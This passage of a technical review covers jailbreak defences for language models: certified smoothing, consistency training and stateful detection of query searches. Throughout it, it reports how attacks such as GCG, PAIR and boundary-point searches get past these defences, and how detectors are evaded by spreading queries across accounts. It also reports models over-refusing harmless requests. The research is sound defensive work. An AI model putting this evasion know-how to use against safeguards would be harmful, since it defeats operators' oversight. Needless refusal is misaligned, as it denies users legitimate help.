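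Rewriting takes a lot of compute, since every copy needs one model call to rewrite it and another to answer it. Rewriting can also preserve an attack. When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, 83 of the paraphrases turned the nonsense suffix into a readable instruction that matched a familiar jailbreak strategy. The other 17 dropped the suffix.

### A certificate for about two tokens

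Semantic smoothing has no proof of robustness. Chen and colleagues obtained a certificate of the kind used for images, but it covers a safety detector that screens prompts, not the model that answers them. Their method makes many noisy copies of a prompt by randomly hiding or replacing tokens, and flags the prompt if the detector's average score over the copies reaches a threshold.

The proof is easiest to follow when the noise hides tokens. Suppose it hides each token with probability β and an attacker changes d tokens. With probability β^d, the noise hides all the changed tokens, and the detector then sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. In the worst case, it misses the attack on all other copies. If the detector flags a share p of the original prompt's noisy copies, it must therefore flag at least

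p − (1 − β^d)

of the altered prompt's copies. When β is 10%, this guaranteed share is at most 10% for one changed token, 1% for two and 0.1% for three, even if the detector flags every copy of the original.

A majority vote would certify nothing at that noise level, so Chen and colleagues flag a prompt when the average score reaches 0.000046, or about 46 alarms in a million copies. At this threshold, the average certified radius is 2.02 tokens for a detector built on GPT-4o and about 1.5 to 1.8 tokens for one built on Llama 3 8B. In a separate setting where the attacker can change only what follows the first ten tokens of the prompt, stronger noise raises the Llama detector's radius to about 6.5 tokens. Raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average radius to zero.

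Such a low threshold could cause many false refusals. Chen and colleagues chose it by testing harmless prompts, but warn that these tests do not estimate the false refusal rate on prompts in general. Each certificate also required a million noisy copies. Everyday use would need fewer, but to be 95% confident that a harmless prompt is below the threshold, an operator would still have to test about 65,000 copies and get no alarms.

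Inside the certified radius, the guarantee holds even against attackers who know everything about the detector, apart from a 1% chance of statistical error per prompt. It covers only token substitutions, not insertions or deletions. Outside the radius, the only evidence comes from attempted attacks. Chen and colleagues' own attack, which used a 20-token suffix, succeeded on 12% to 20% of requests to models protected by these two kinds of token noise.

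### Training the model to read partly hidden prompts

A model that recognizes harmful requests from fragments should tolerate more noise. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on prompts with randomly hidden tokens, then took a majority vote over copies of each prompt altered in the same way. They recommend keeping 70% of the user's tokens in each copy. They report that the GCG attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and that the vote withstands an average of 14.6 changed tokens.

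The second claim doesn't follow from their proof. If a copy keeps 70% of the tokens, it misses one particular changed token only 30% of the time. A single change could therefore turn a unanimous vote to refuse into a 30% minority, so the vote certifies nothing. In general, if a copy misses all the changed tokens with probability ρ, the proof requires the winning decision to lead by more than

2 − 2ρ

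but the theorem requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ. For one changed token, the proof asks for a lead of 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 1, while the theorem asks for 0.4.

Even under the theorem's mistaken rule, a radius of 14.6 is impossible, because a unanimous vote over the 100,000 copies Cheng and colleagues used per prompt would certify at most seven changed tokens after allowing for sampling error. Under the rule in the proof, keeping 30% of the tokens could certify one change, and keeping 10% could certify six. But accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was only 34.2% when the copies kept 10% of the tokens, compared with 68.3% when they kept 90%.

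It is unclear how much worse the recommended setting makes the model for harmless users, because the paper reports an accuracy of 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another, apparently for the same test. Ordinary prompts took 1.95 seconds each, compared with 0.85 seconds for the undefended model.

The low attack success rates don't depend on the theorem, so the defense may still work well in practice. But the experiments used standard attacks, including two that write readable prompts, and the paper describes no attack designed to account for the random hiding of tokens.

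### Damaging each copy and then repairing it

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two earlier approaches. The method damages each copy with random changes to characters or words, then repairs it with one of Ji and colleagues' seven rewrites. The damage breaks fragile suffixes, and the repair gives the model normal text to evaluate. If the model answers a majority of the copies, the system answers the original prompt, so harmless users don't receive a reply to a garbled question.

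Robey and colleagues had described a similar rule for SmoothLLM, but as printed, it returns the model's answer to the original prompt when the vote is to refuse. If the attack works on the undefended model, that answer would be harmful. They presumably meant to return it when the vote is not to refuse.

Lin and colleagues' guarantee certifies no distance. It shows that a vote over N copies refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses each copy with probability at least

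1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

For ten copies and ε = 5%, the required chance of refusing each copy is 89%, so the guarantee assumes that the model already refuses most altered copies of the attack. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but for 11 copies and an 80% chance of refusing each, it gives an overall refusal rate of at least 86%, when the exact figure is 98.8%. For two copies, the lightweight setting they also tested, and the same ε, the formula requires a probability above 1, so it gives no guarantee.

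They also give the number of changes each copy needs, but this requires the further assumption that the refusal rate rises at least in proportion to that number. An attack that still works after many changes could violate this assumption, as it could SmoothLLM's.

The experimental results are more useful than the guarantee. Existing PAIR prompts succeeded 98% of the time on undefended Vicuna and 20% of the time with the defense. When Lin and colleagues aimed the attack at the defended model, it succeeded 22% of the time. On GPT-3.5, the three rates were 56%, 12% and 16%. The defense lowered the share of harmless instructions that GPT-3.5 followed only slightly, from 63.2% to 61.2%. A vote over ten copies took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single run.

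PAIR was the only attack they adapted to the defense. AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several strategies, still succeeded 38% of the time on Vicuna and 31% on GPT-3.5 without adaptation. Erase-and-check, an older defense that deletes parts of the prompt and screens what remains, did better against the adaptive PAIR attack, limiting it to success rates of 12% and 10%. But with that defense, GPT-3.5 followed only 47.2% of harmless instructions.

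None of the models in these tests is newer than 2024, so the success rates may be weak evidence of how much voting would add to a current system's safeguards.

### Edit distance and meaning

The certificates that do cover a distance count changed tokens, but the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of whether a request is still harmful. Consider three questions, counting whole words for simplicity:

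- "How do I get through my neighbor's locked front door without a key?"
- "How do I get through my own locked front door without a key?"
- "Which tricks open the house next door if its owners have locked up?"

The second question differs from the first by one word, but it is harmless and a locksmith would answer it. The third makes much the same request as the first, but all 13 words differ when compared position by position. A certificate covering up to two changed words would require the detector to flag the second question whenever it flags the first, but would not cover the third.

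More noise can't realistically extend the certificate to the third question. For a majority vote to cover 13 changed words, the noise would have to hide all 13 at once in at least half of the copies. That means hiding each word about 95% of the time, which would leave the detector with less than one visible word per copy on average. The detector might well recognize the third question anyway, but the certificate wouldn't guarantee it.

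Chen and colleagues marked the fewest tokens in each harmful request whose removal would eliminate the harmful intent. From these counts, they estimated that a correct detector should keep its decision for at most 2.12 changes on average. Their GPT-4o certificate of 2.02 tokens is already close to that limit. Certifying a much larger radius around these short requests would guarantee refusals of prompts that are no longer harmful.

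In their tests of changes after the first ten tokens, the certified radius becomes infinite when the noise replaces every later token, because nothing the attacker can change reaches the detector. The detector would then treat a dangerous request the same as that request followed by "refuse this and explain why it is dangerous".

Voting over paraphrases comes closer to the changes an attacker would make, but the same proof is hard to apply because it needs a minimum probability that two prompts will produce identical altered copies. With hidden tokens, that probability is β^d. When a language model writes the paraphrases, nobody knows a minimum that holds for every harmful rewording, and an attacker can search for a wording whose paraphrases rarely match those of the original request.

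## Training models to refuse consistently across rewordings

Developers can train a model to respond to a disguised harmful request as it already responds to the plain one, a method researchers call consistency training. Voting over altered copies of a prompt, by contrast, requires extra model runs for every prompt and leaves the model itself as inconsistent as before. Consistency training adds no computation once training is over, but it provides no certified guarantee, so the evidence for it comes entirely from tests. In those tests, trained models accept far fewer harmful requests, but they often refuse more harmless ones too. The tests seldom separately measure performance on kinds of rewording that were left out of training.

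### The plain request sets the target

Suppose a model refuses "How do I get through my neighbor's locked front door without a key?" but answers when the same question appears inside a made-up story. In the method that Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied to refusals, the developer first records the model's response y to the plain request x, here a refusal. The developer then trains the model to produce y when it receives the disguised request x̃. The loss for one pair is

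L = −[log π(y₁ | x̃) + log π(y₂ | x̃, y₁) + …]

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the recorded response, given the disguised request and the tokens before it. If the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.1.

Nobody has to write the refusals, and the developer can record new ones whenever the model's rules change. But the method trains the model to treat a disguised request the way it treats the plain one, even if it handles the plain one badly. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only requests that the model refused when plain and answered when disguised, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* (2026) shows why such a filter matters. It tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models deliberately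 given bad habits. The training generally reduced some of these habits but increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), four of five methods raised the average sycophancy rate by 4 to 8 percentage points, though individual runs differed from each other by more than that.

Irpan and colleagues also tried a second loss, which compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The loss is the average squared distance between the activations for the disguised prompt and the original model's activations for the plain prompt, taken over all layers and the closing tokens that the two prompts share.

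The table gives the share of disguised harmful requests that two Google models accepted, and their false refusal rates on two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Model and training | Harmful accepted, ClearHarm | Harmful accepted, WildguardTest | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
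| Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded responses | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before training | 76.4% | 55.5% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, recorded responses | 11.0% | 18.4% | 7.0% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, activations | 56.3% | 38.7% | 5.8% | 0.0% |

Training on recorded responses prevented most of the harmful answers, but on Gemini it also raised false refusals on WildJailbreak from about 2 to 28 out of roughly 105 prompts. Training on activations caused fewer false refusals but prevented far fewer harmful answers. Irpan and colleagues left harmless examples out of the training to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would fix the false refusals.

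### Scoring the model's own responses

A model that trains on a recorded refusal practices only how to continue a refusal. It gets no practice at turning back once it has begun to comply. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, therefore let the model write its own responses during training:

1. The model receives the disguised request and writes a response.
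2. A frozen copy of the original model receives the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that response.
3. The training makes tokens less likely if the model favors them more than the frozen copy does, and more likely if it favors them less.

For each token, the quantity to reduce is

δ = log π(token | x̃, earlier tokens) − log π₀(token | x, earlier tokens)

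where π₀ is the frozen copy. Suppose the model starts its response with "Sure" 80% of the time after the disguised request, and the copy would do so 1% of the time after the plain one. Then δ is 4.4, and the training pushes that opening down. "On-policy" means that the responses come from the model as it currently is, so the corrections apply to the mistakes it currently makes.

Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests, each with one disguised version, and tested on a separate 100. They first tested with fixed disguises. Then they trained an attacker model against each defended model and gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 test requests, letting it revise after seeing the responses. The last three columns show scores on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions).

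| Model | Training | Harmful accepted, fixed disguises | Harmful accepted, adaptive attacker | Science | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | Recorded responses | 0% | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | On-policy | 0% | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
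| Qwen3 8B | Recorded responses | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | On-policy | 0% | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Recorded responses | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | On-policy | 1.1% | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

On-policy training nearly eliminated successful attacks on all three models. The test used 83 requests, so a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Qwen3 8B lost 19 points on science and 22 on mathematics, which is more than the "minimal" capability loss described in the paper's title.

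The perfect safety score of gpt-oss-20b after training on recorded responses may also reflect lost ability, since a model that can solve only 7% of the mathematics problems may be unable to give a useful harmful answer. Some of this loss may come from the training settings. Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for recorded responses as for on-policy training. They also went through the examples five to nine times, while Irpan and colleagues went through theirs once. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the on-policy advantage comes from the method.

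The disguises used in training and testing were all role-play or invented scenarios in one style, mostly from one public collection. The adaptive attacker also started from examples in that style. A model could do well on these tests by learning to refuse prompts that contain such stories, without recognizing the harmful request inside them. Testing the models on harmless requests inside similar stories would reveal this, but Han and colleagues give no false refusal rates for these models.

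### The easiest way to be consistent

A model can be perfectly consistent by refusing everything. If the training pairs contain only harmful requests, nothing in the loss penalizes this, and a model can come close to it quickly. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) tested a method closely related to on-policy consistency training, with and without harmless prompts in the training data. After one round of training without them, Llama 3 8B answered none of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 75.6% when they were included.

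Including harmless prompts in training did not prevent over-refusal over more rounds. After five rounds on Qwen2.5 14B, the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell from 100% to 14%, but the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered also fell, from 84% to 31%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed (78.9% to 78.2%), so a developer who checked only for lost knowledge would have missed the increase in refusals. Refusals of prompts containing words with a second, violent meaning rose from 8% to 68%. One response called it inappropriate to terminate a Python process, which means stopping a program, and then gave the commands for doing it.

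### Finding harmless prompts near the boundary

A model already answers most harmless prompts, so to correct false refusals, a developer has to find the ones it is likely to refuse. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's internal representations to find them. Its method, RASS, starts with harmful prompts and has a language model rewrite them as harmless prompts that still sound risky. It then records the target model's activations at the last token of each prompt and reduces them to a few dimensions, so that each prompt becomes a point.

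Let v be the direction from the average harmful prompt to the average of the harmless prompts that several models wrongly refused. RASS scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between v and the line from the harmful reference point to the candidate. After another model removes any candidates that are still harmful, RASS keeps those with the highest scores.

For example, if the harmful reference point is at (0, 0) and v points along the first axis, a candidate at (3, 1) scores 0.95 and one at (0, 3) scores 0. A candidate at (30, 10) also scores 0.95, although it is ten times as far from the reference point. The score can therefore identify prompts in a promising direction, but it doesn't measure how close they are to the boundary.

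Pan and colleagues used the method to build MORBench, a set of 8,400 prompts in seven languages. Llama 2 7B refused 61.3% of the English prompts, compared with 6.0% of the pool they came from. For the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose only from 1.3% to 2.4%. Models from both families had helped pick the wrongly refused reference prompts, so the benchmark may suit them better than others.

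Finding such prompts was easier than fixing the refusals. Pan and colleagues trained two models to prefer an answer from GPT-4o over their own response on 2,400 selected prompts. On the hard portion of OR-Bench, the false refusal rate of Llama 2 fell from 76.5% to 73.8%, and that of Qwen2.5 from 52.3% to 49.5%. Training on randomly chosen prompts gave 75.1% and 50.8%, so careful selection prevented about 13 more false refusals per 1,000 prompts. On MORBench, the rates fell by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points. Pan and colleagues do not report how many harmful requests the models accepted afterwards, so it is unclear whether the training also made them less safe.

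### Training on matched pairs

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same politics. Training on refusals alone made the model refuse far too many harmless requests. In one version, its refusal rate on the harmful political prompts rose from 9% to 85%, while its false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

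They then turned harmful training prompts into matched pairs on the same topic, with one prompt asking for manipulation and the other for something harmless. The ablation that isolates this step added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the refusal training. The loss on these prompts penalizes the model for departing from the original model's answers. The table shows the results on 1,539 pairs not used in training.

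| Training | False refusals, harmless prompts | Harmful prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 32.94% (507) | 8.12% (125) |
| Refusals and harmless counterparts | 4.16% (64) | 12.28% (189) |

The harmless counterparts prevented 443 false refusals, but the model accepted 64 more harmful prompts, an increase of about 50%. The evaluation recorded only whether the model refused, so some of those 64 prompts may have received useless answers.

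When trained on refusals only, the model handled both sides correctly in at most 67.1% of pairs, because it answered only that share of the harmless prompts. When the training included the counterparts, it did so in at least 83.6% of pairs, even if the errors on the two sides never fell in the same pair. The model therefore separated the two kinds of request better overall. However, it may have become more willing to answer in general without becoming more sensitive to the differences between requests, and López-Ávila and colleagues don't compare it with a model that only has a more lenient refusal threshold. The results also all concern one topic and mostly one model.

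### Ignoring a word that matters

A model can be too consistent, giving the same output even when a rewording changes the meaning. A classifier for duplicate questions should label "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" as duplicates. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" in the first question makes it ask for the opposite, but Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found in *Balanced Adversarial Training* that a classifier still labeled the two as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

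Training a model to ignore rewording can make it more likely to miss changes in meaning. Chen and colleagues trained two language classifiers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and randomly swapped words for synonyms during training to teach them to ignore such swaps. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11% on one classifier and from 31% to 10% on the other. But the classifiers also more often wrongly kept the same answer when a word was replaced with its opposite, with the error rate rising from 56% to 63% on the first and from 56% to 67% on the second.

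Jacobsen (2019) described the same problem in image classifiers in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) traces it to a mismatch between the distance measure used in training and the differences people care about. If a small change can turn one handwritten digit into another, a classifier that ignores all changes of that size must get some digits wrong. Classifiers that were more robust in the usual sense disagreed with people more often about such images.

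In refusals, the equivalent mistake would be to treat a request about "my own locked front door" like one about "my neighbor's locked front door". If the model refuses both, the first is a false refusal. If it answers both, an attacker gets a harmful prompt that the model accepts. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much of a prompt and that their tests for this were not exhaustive.

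The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is to train on both kinds of change at once. One version of their method adds the following terms to the ordinary loss:

α × d(x, x_same) + β × max(0, m − d(x, x_different))

Here d is the distance between the model's representations of two texts. The first term pulls a text and its synonym version together, and the second pushes the text and its antonym version apart until they are at least m apart. With a similar loss, one classifier's failure rate on antonyms was 34%, compared with 57% after ordinary training. Its failure rate on synonyms was 26%, compared with 37% after ordinary training and 11% after training on synonyms alone. Adding antonyms to the training therefore lost more than half of the consistency gained from synonyms alone. Training on the political pairs applies the same idea to refusals, and it also reduced safety somewhat on the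 harmful side.

### Unfamiliar kinds of rewording

A test can show whether consistency training removes gaps or moves them elsewhere only if it uses kinds of rewording that the training did not include. Irpan and colleagues tested a mix of familiar and unfamiliar disguises, but they report only the combined results. Gemma 3 27B's acceptance of harmful requests fell about sevenfold on ClearHarm but only threefold on WildguardTest. The smaller drop might mean that the training transferred poorly to less familiar wordings, but it might also reflect the different requests in the two sets.

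The other tests more closely resemble the training data. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' training included every kind of disguise in their final test, though with different requests. López-Ávila and colleagues generated their test pairs with the same procedure as their training pairs, but from an older set of prompts.

Qwen3 4B is the best candidate for a model in which training moved a gap to other wordings instead of closing it. After training on recorded responses, it accepted none of the fixed disguises but 16.9% of the requests from the adaptive attacker. This could happen without a new kind of wording. If each attempt had an independent 0.46% chance of success, 40 attempts would succeed at least once for about 17% of requests, while a test with one attempt per request would usually find nothing. The fixed test may have been too short to find gaps that already existed.

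Gautam, Shah and colleagues report cases in which consistency training against one type of failure made models more robust to another. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested their Qwen model with a type of attack not used in its training, making it continue from the first words of a harmful answer. It returned to a refusal more often than a model trained on fixed refusals did. Neither result involves a new way of rewording a request, but both make it less likely that the models only memorized particular disguises.

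On present evidence, consistency training clearly shrinks the gaps in refusal for the kinds of rewording it covers, but it is not yet known how much of the improvement carries over to other kinds. None of these papers reports a direct test of this for refusals. Such a test would leave one kind of rewording out of the training, such as the changes in grammatical form that affected all 16 of Klerings and colleagues' models, and measure how often the model accepts harmful requests reworded that way before and after training.

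They also don't compare methods at the same false refusal rate, or compare the trained model with one that lacks this training but votes over altered copies of the prompt. The second comparison would show whether the training is worth doing.

Finally, none of these papers measures how often a trained model's decision changes when the same request is reworded. ParaGuard's results suggested that how often a model refuses is separate from how consistently it refuses, so a lower attack success rate doesn't by itself mean more consistent refusals.

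## Detecting a search from its sequence of queries

A developer who can't close every gap in a refusal boundary may still be able to detect people searching for one. Stateful detection examines the sequence of queries, which usually looks unusual as a whole even though any single query may look ordinary. It has worked well against attacks on image classifiers when the attacks weren't designed to evade it. Searches for accepted prompts are harder to detect, partly because people with harmless requests also reword them after a refusal.

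### The trace that a search leaves

An attacker who follows a boundary has to keep sending queries close to it. HopSkipJump, for example, sends 100 or more nearly identical images around a boundary point. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compared consecutive queries from three attacks on ImageNet classifiers with randomly chosen pairs of ordinary pictures. On average, the attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together.

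The responses are also unusual. When an attacker searches near a boundary, about half the queries are refused. An attacker who keeps rewording a refused request is refused almost every time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the first success comes after an average of 99 refusals. Either kind of search leaves a record of many similar queries, many of them refused.

### Comparing queries within one account

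Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that stores each account's queries to an image classifier. It handles a new image in three steps:

1. A small neural network converts the image into 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar numbers to a picture and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and different numbers to unrelated pictures.
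2. The detector finds the 50 stored queries with the closest numbers and averages the 50 distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The operator then closes the account and clears its history.

The next table shows how the detector performed on CIFAR-10. NES is an attack that estimates gradients from many nearby queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average alarms | Queries per alarm |
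|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Best attack designed to evade the detector | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |

The detector needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison, and the two standard attacks trigger an alarm almost as soon as it has them. The attacker loses an account with each alarm, so the Boundary Attack needs about 288 accounts to produce one altered image.

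That minimum now looks too high. The 2026 attack described earlier needed a median of 39 queries to get any wrong label on ImageNet, so it would usually finish before this detector could respond. Chen and colleagues tested mainly targeted attacks, which take longer. They also point out that the detector can't stop someone who will accept any mislabeled picture. Their classifier mislabeled 8% of ordinary pictures, so an attacker would need to try an average of 13 unrelated pictures to find one.

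They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training pictures would cause a false alarm if a user sent them all in random order. At that rate, an account that sends 1,000 unrelated pictures has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance should be lower for a new account, because a short history contains fewer close matches. Still, closing an account at its first alarm would be harsh on heavy users.

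### Matching fingerprints across all users

An attacker with several accounts can resume a search where the closed account stopped. Blacklight therefore compares each query with recent queries from all users. To do this quickly, it reduces every image to a compact fingerprint:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 on the 0 to 255 scale, which erases most small changes.
2. It writes the values in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it. A CIFAR-10 picture produces 3,053 overlapping windows.
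3. It converts each window into a number with a hash function, which gives identical windows the same number and different windows apparently unrelated ones. The calculation includes a secret value, so attackers can't work out the numbers themselves.
4. It sorts the numbers and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.

Blacklight rejects a query if more than 25 of the 50 numbers in its fingerprint match those of any stored fingerprint. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so two images with few differences have nearly the same fingerprint. Blacklight can check a fingerprint against 100,000 others in a few milliseconds, whereas comparing one ImageNet picture directly with a million others took 23 minutes.

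Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four sets of images. It detected every attack, usually after two to seven queries, but after 19 to 48 for the Boundary Attack. False alarms stayed below 0.1%. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Attackers who kept switching accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the account-based detector.

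The difference comes from how many of the attacker's queries each detector flags. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged 69% of the Boundary Attack's queries and at least 96% of the other attacks' queries. The account-based detector flagged less than 2%. It can flag at most one query in 51, because each alarm clears its history and it then needs 50 more queries before it can raise another.

A false alarm also does less harm if it leads to a rejected query rather than a closed account. But attackers who adapt to the detector have since greatly weakened defenses that rely on similarity between individual queries.

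### The trade-off with false alarms

An operator can catch queries that are less alike by lowering the similarity needed for an alarm, but the detector will then flag more ordinary users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived limits on how well any such detector can perform.

In their simplest model, the detector rounds each of an image's d pixel values to a whole number and flags a query if all the rounded values match those of an earlier query. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to every value. Let f be the false alarm rate, and let q = 2Φ(0.5/β) − 1, which is the chance that a value in the middle of its rounding interval stays inside it. The detection rate can be at most

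1 − (1 − f)(1 − q^d)

(The formula in the paper uses the chance that every value leaves its interval, when the proof needs the chance that at least one does. With many pixel values, the printed limit is practically 100% and rules nothing out.)

For an image with 100 pixel values and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the limit is 92% when β is 0.15 and 29% when β is 0.20. A modest increase in the spacing of the probes can therefore hide most of them, but it also makes the attacker's estimates of the boundary's direction less accurate.

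Raising the false alarm rate in this formula from 0.1% to 1% lifts the lower limit only slightly, from 28.7% to 29.4%. A second theorem covers detectors with an adjustable threshold, but it restricts detection only when the probes are about as far apart as unrelated pictures. The experiments are better evidence of a trade-off between detection and false alarms. Hooda and colleagues varied the thresholds of Blacklight and a similar detector called PIHA, testing them on up to a million ordinary images. Higher detection rates always came with more false alarms, and wider spacing between the attacker's queries made the trade-off worse.

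### Using the whole sequence

A detector can improve on this trade-off by using more than the similarity of one pair of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a low minimum, then adds up the similarities within each connected group.

Suppose an attacker sends 40 queries, each sharing 30% of its fingerprint with the one before. None would reach Blacklight's 50% threshold, but the 39 similarities between consecutive queries add up to 11.7. Two harmless pictures with a similarity of 90% would trigger Blacklight, although their total is only 0.9. A statistical test picks out the groups of queries with unusually high totals, and a neural network then checks whether each group looks like a search, with clusters of probes around one point and then a step to the next.

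Against attacks that adapt to the detector, this method reduced the average success rate to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% for Blacklight and 87.72% for PIHA. It wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless queries on average, but it needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, compared with about five for the other two. The neural network also trained on examples of the same six attacks used in testing, so an unfamiliar kind of search might succeed more often.

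*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector that groups similar queries and tests whether the classifier's successive scores for one label are related within each group. In a search they should be, because the attacker chooses each query in response to earlier results. Stills from a security camera can be just as similar to each other, but their scores should vary without such a pattern. The operator can run this test even if users see only labels.

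The researchers mixed attack queries with 7,000 harmless pictures, including 2,000 camera stills. The table shows averages over five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries detected | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: attack queries detected | ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for this test | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
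| Similarity and changes in scores | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Blacklight's false alarm rate was below 0.1% on unrelated pictures. Here the camera stills made up 29% of the harmless queries, so flagging nearly all of them would explain most of the 31%. A false alarm rate measured on one group of users may greatly underestimate the rate for another group that often sends similar queries.

### Matching paraphrases

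In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a UK AI Security Institute study published in February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report that an automated search succeeded against leading deployed classifiers when its only feedback was whether each query was flagged. The search caused many flags, which they see as a reason to monitor across interactions.

An operator can't apply the image detectors to prompts unchanged, because similar wording doesn't reliably indicate similar requests, as the earlier questions about locked doors showed. Suppose a detector compares runs of three consecutive words, much as Blacklight compares windows of pixels, and links prompts that share more than half of them. It would link the question about a neighbor's front door to the harmless one about the user's own door, which shares eight of its 11 runs, but not to the paraphrase about the house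 next door, which shares none.

A detector that compares meanings would be better at linking paraphrased prompts, but it might also link many harmless prompts. A locksmithing student may ask 30 questions about locks in an evening, and a company may put thousands of customer emails through the same template. The operator can reduce these false alarms by counting only refused prompts, since the system should accept most of the student's and company's prompts.

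### Innocent rewording after a false refusal

Counting refusals doesn't help detect a search when the refusals are mistakes, because someone whose harmless question is refused has a good reason to rephrase it, perhaps several times. Testing for changes in scores may not help either. This user also chooses each new wording in response to the last refusal, so successive scores could be related as they are in an attack. An attacker who sends independent random rewordings might show no such pattern.

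Some developers knowingly accept more false refusals. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Blocked requests go to a weaker model, whose answers may satisfy some users enough that they don't try again.

The number of refusals in a row could help separate attackers from users with harmless requests. If each rewording of a harmless request has a 50% chance of acceptance, only about one user in 1,000 would be refused ten times in a row. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would be refused ten times in a row about 90% of the time.

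But refusals tend to cluster on particular requests, which makes this test less reliable. Imagine 10,000 users who keep rewording a harmless request after a false refusal, and 100 attackers. If every harmless rewording had the same 50% chance of refusal, a limit of ten refusals would flag about ten innocent users and 90 attackers. If the system instead refused 5% of the harmless requests however users worded them, and the rest kept the 50% chance, the limit would flag about 509 innocent users, and 85% of all flags would be wrong. In practice, many people would give up before the tenth refusal, so this example probably overstates the problem, though we can't estimate by how much from the published false alarm rates for images.

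### How account limits change the number of successes

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes is

number of accounts × attempts per account × p

The table uses p = 0.001 and assumes that the operator closes each account after a fixed number of attempts.

| Attempts before closure | Expected successes, 1 account | Expected successes, 10 accounts | Expected successes, 100 accounts | Accounts per expected success |
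|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 | 50 |
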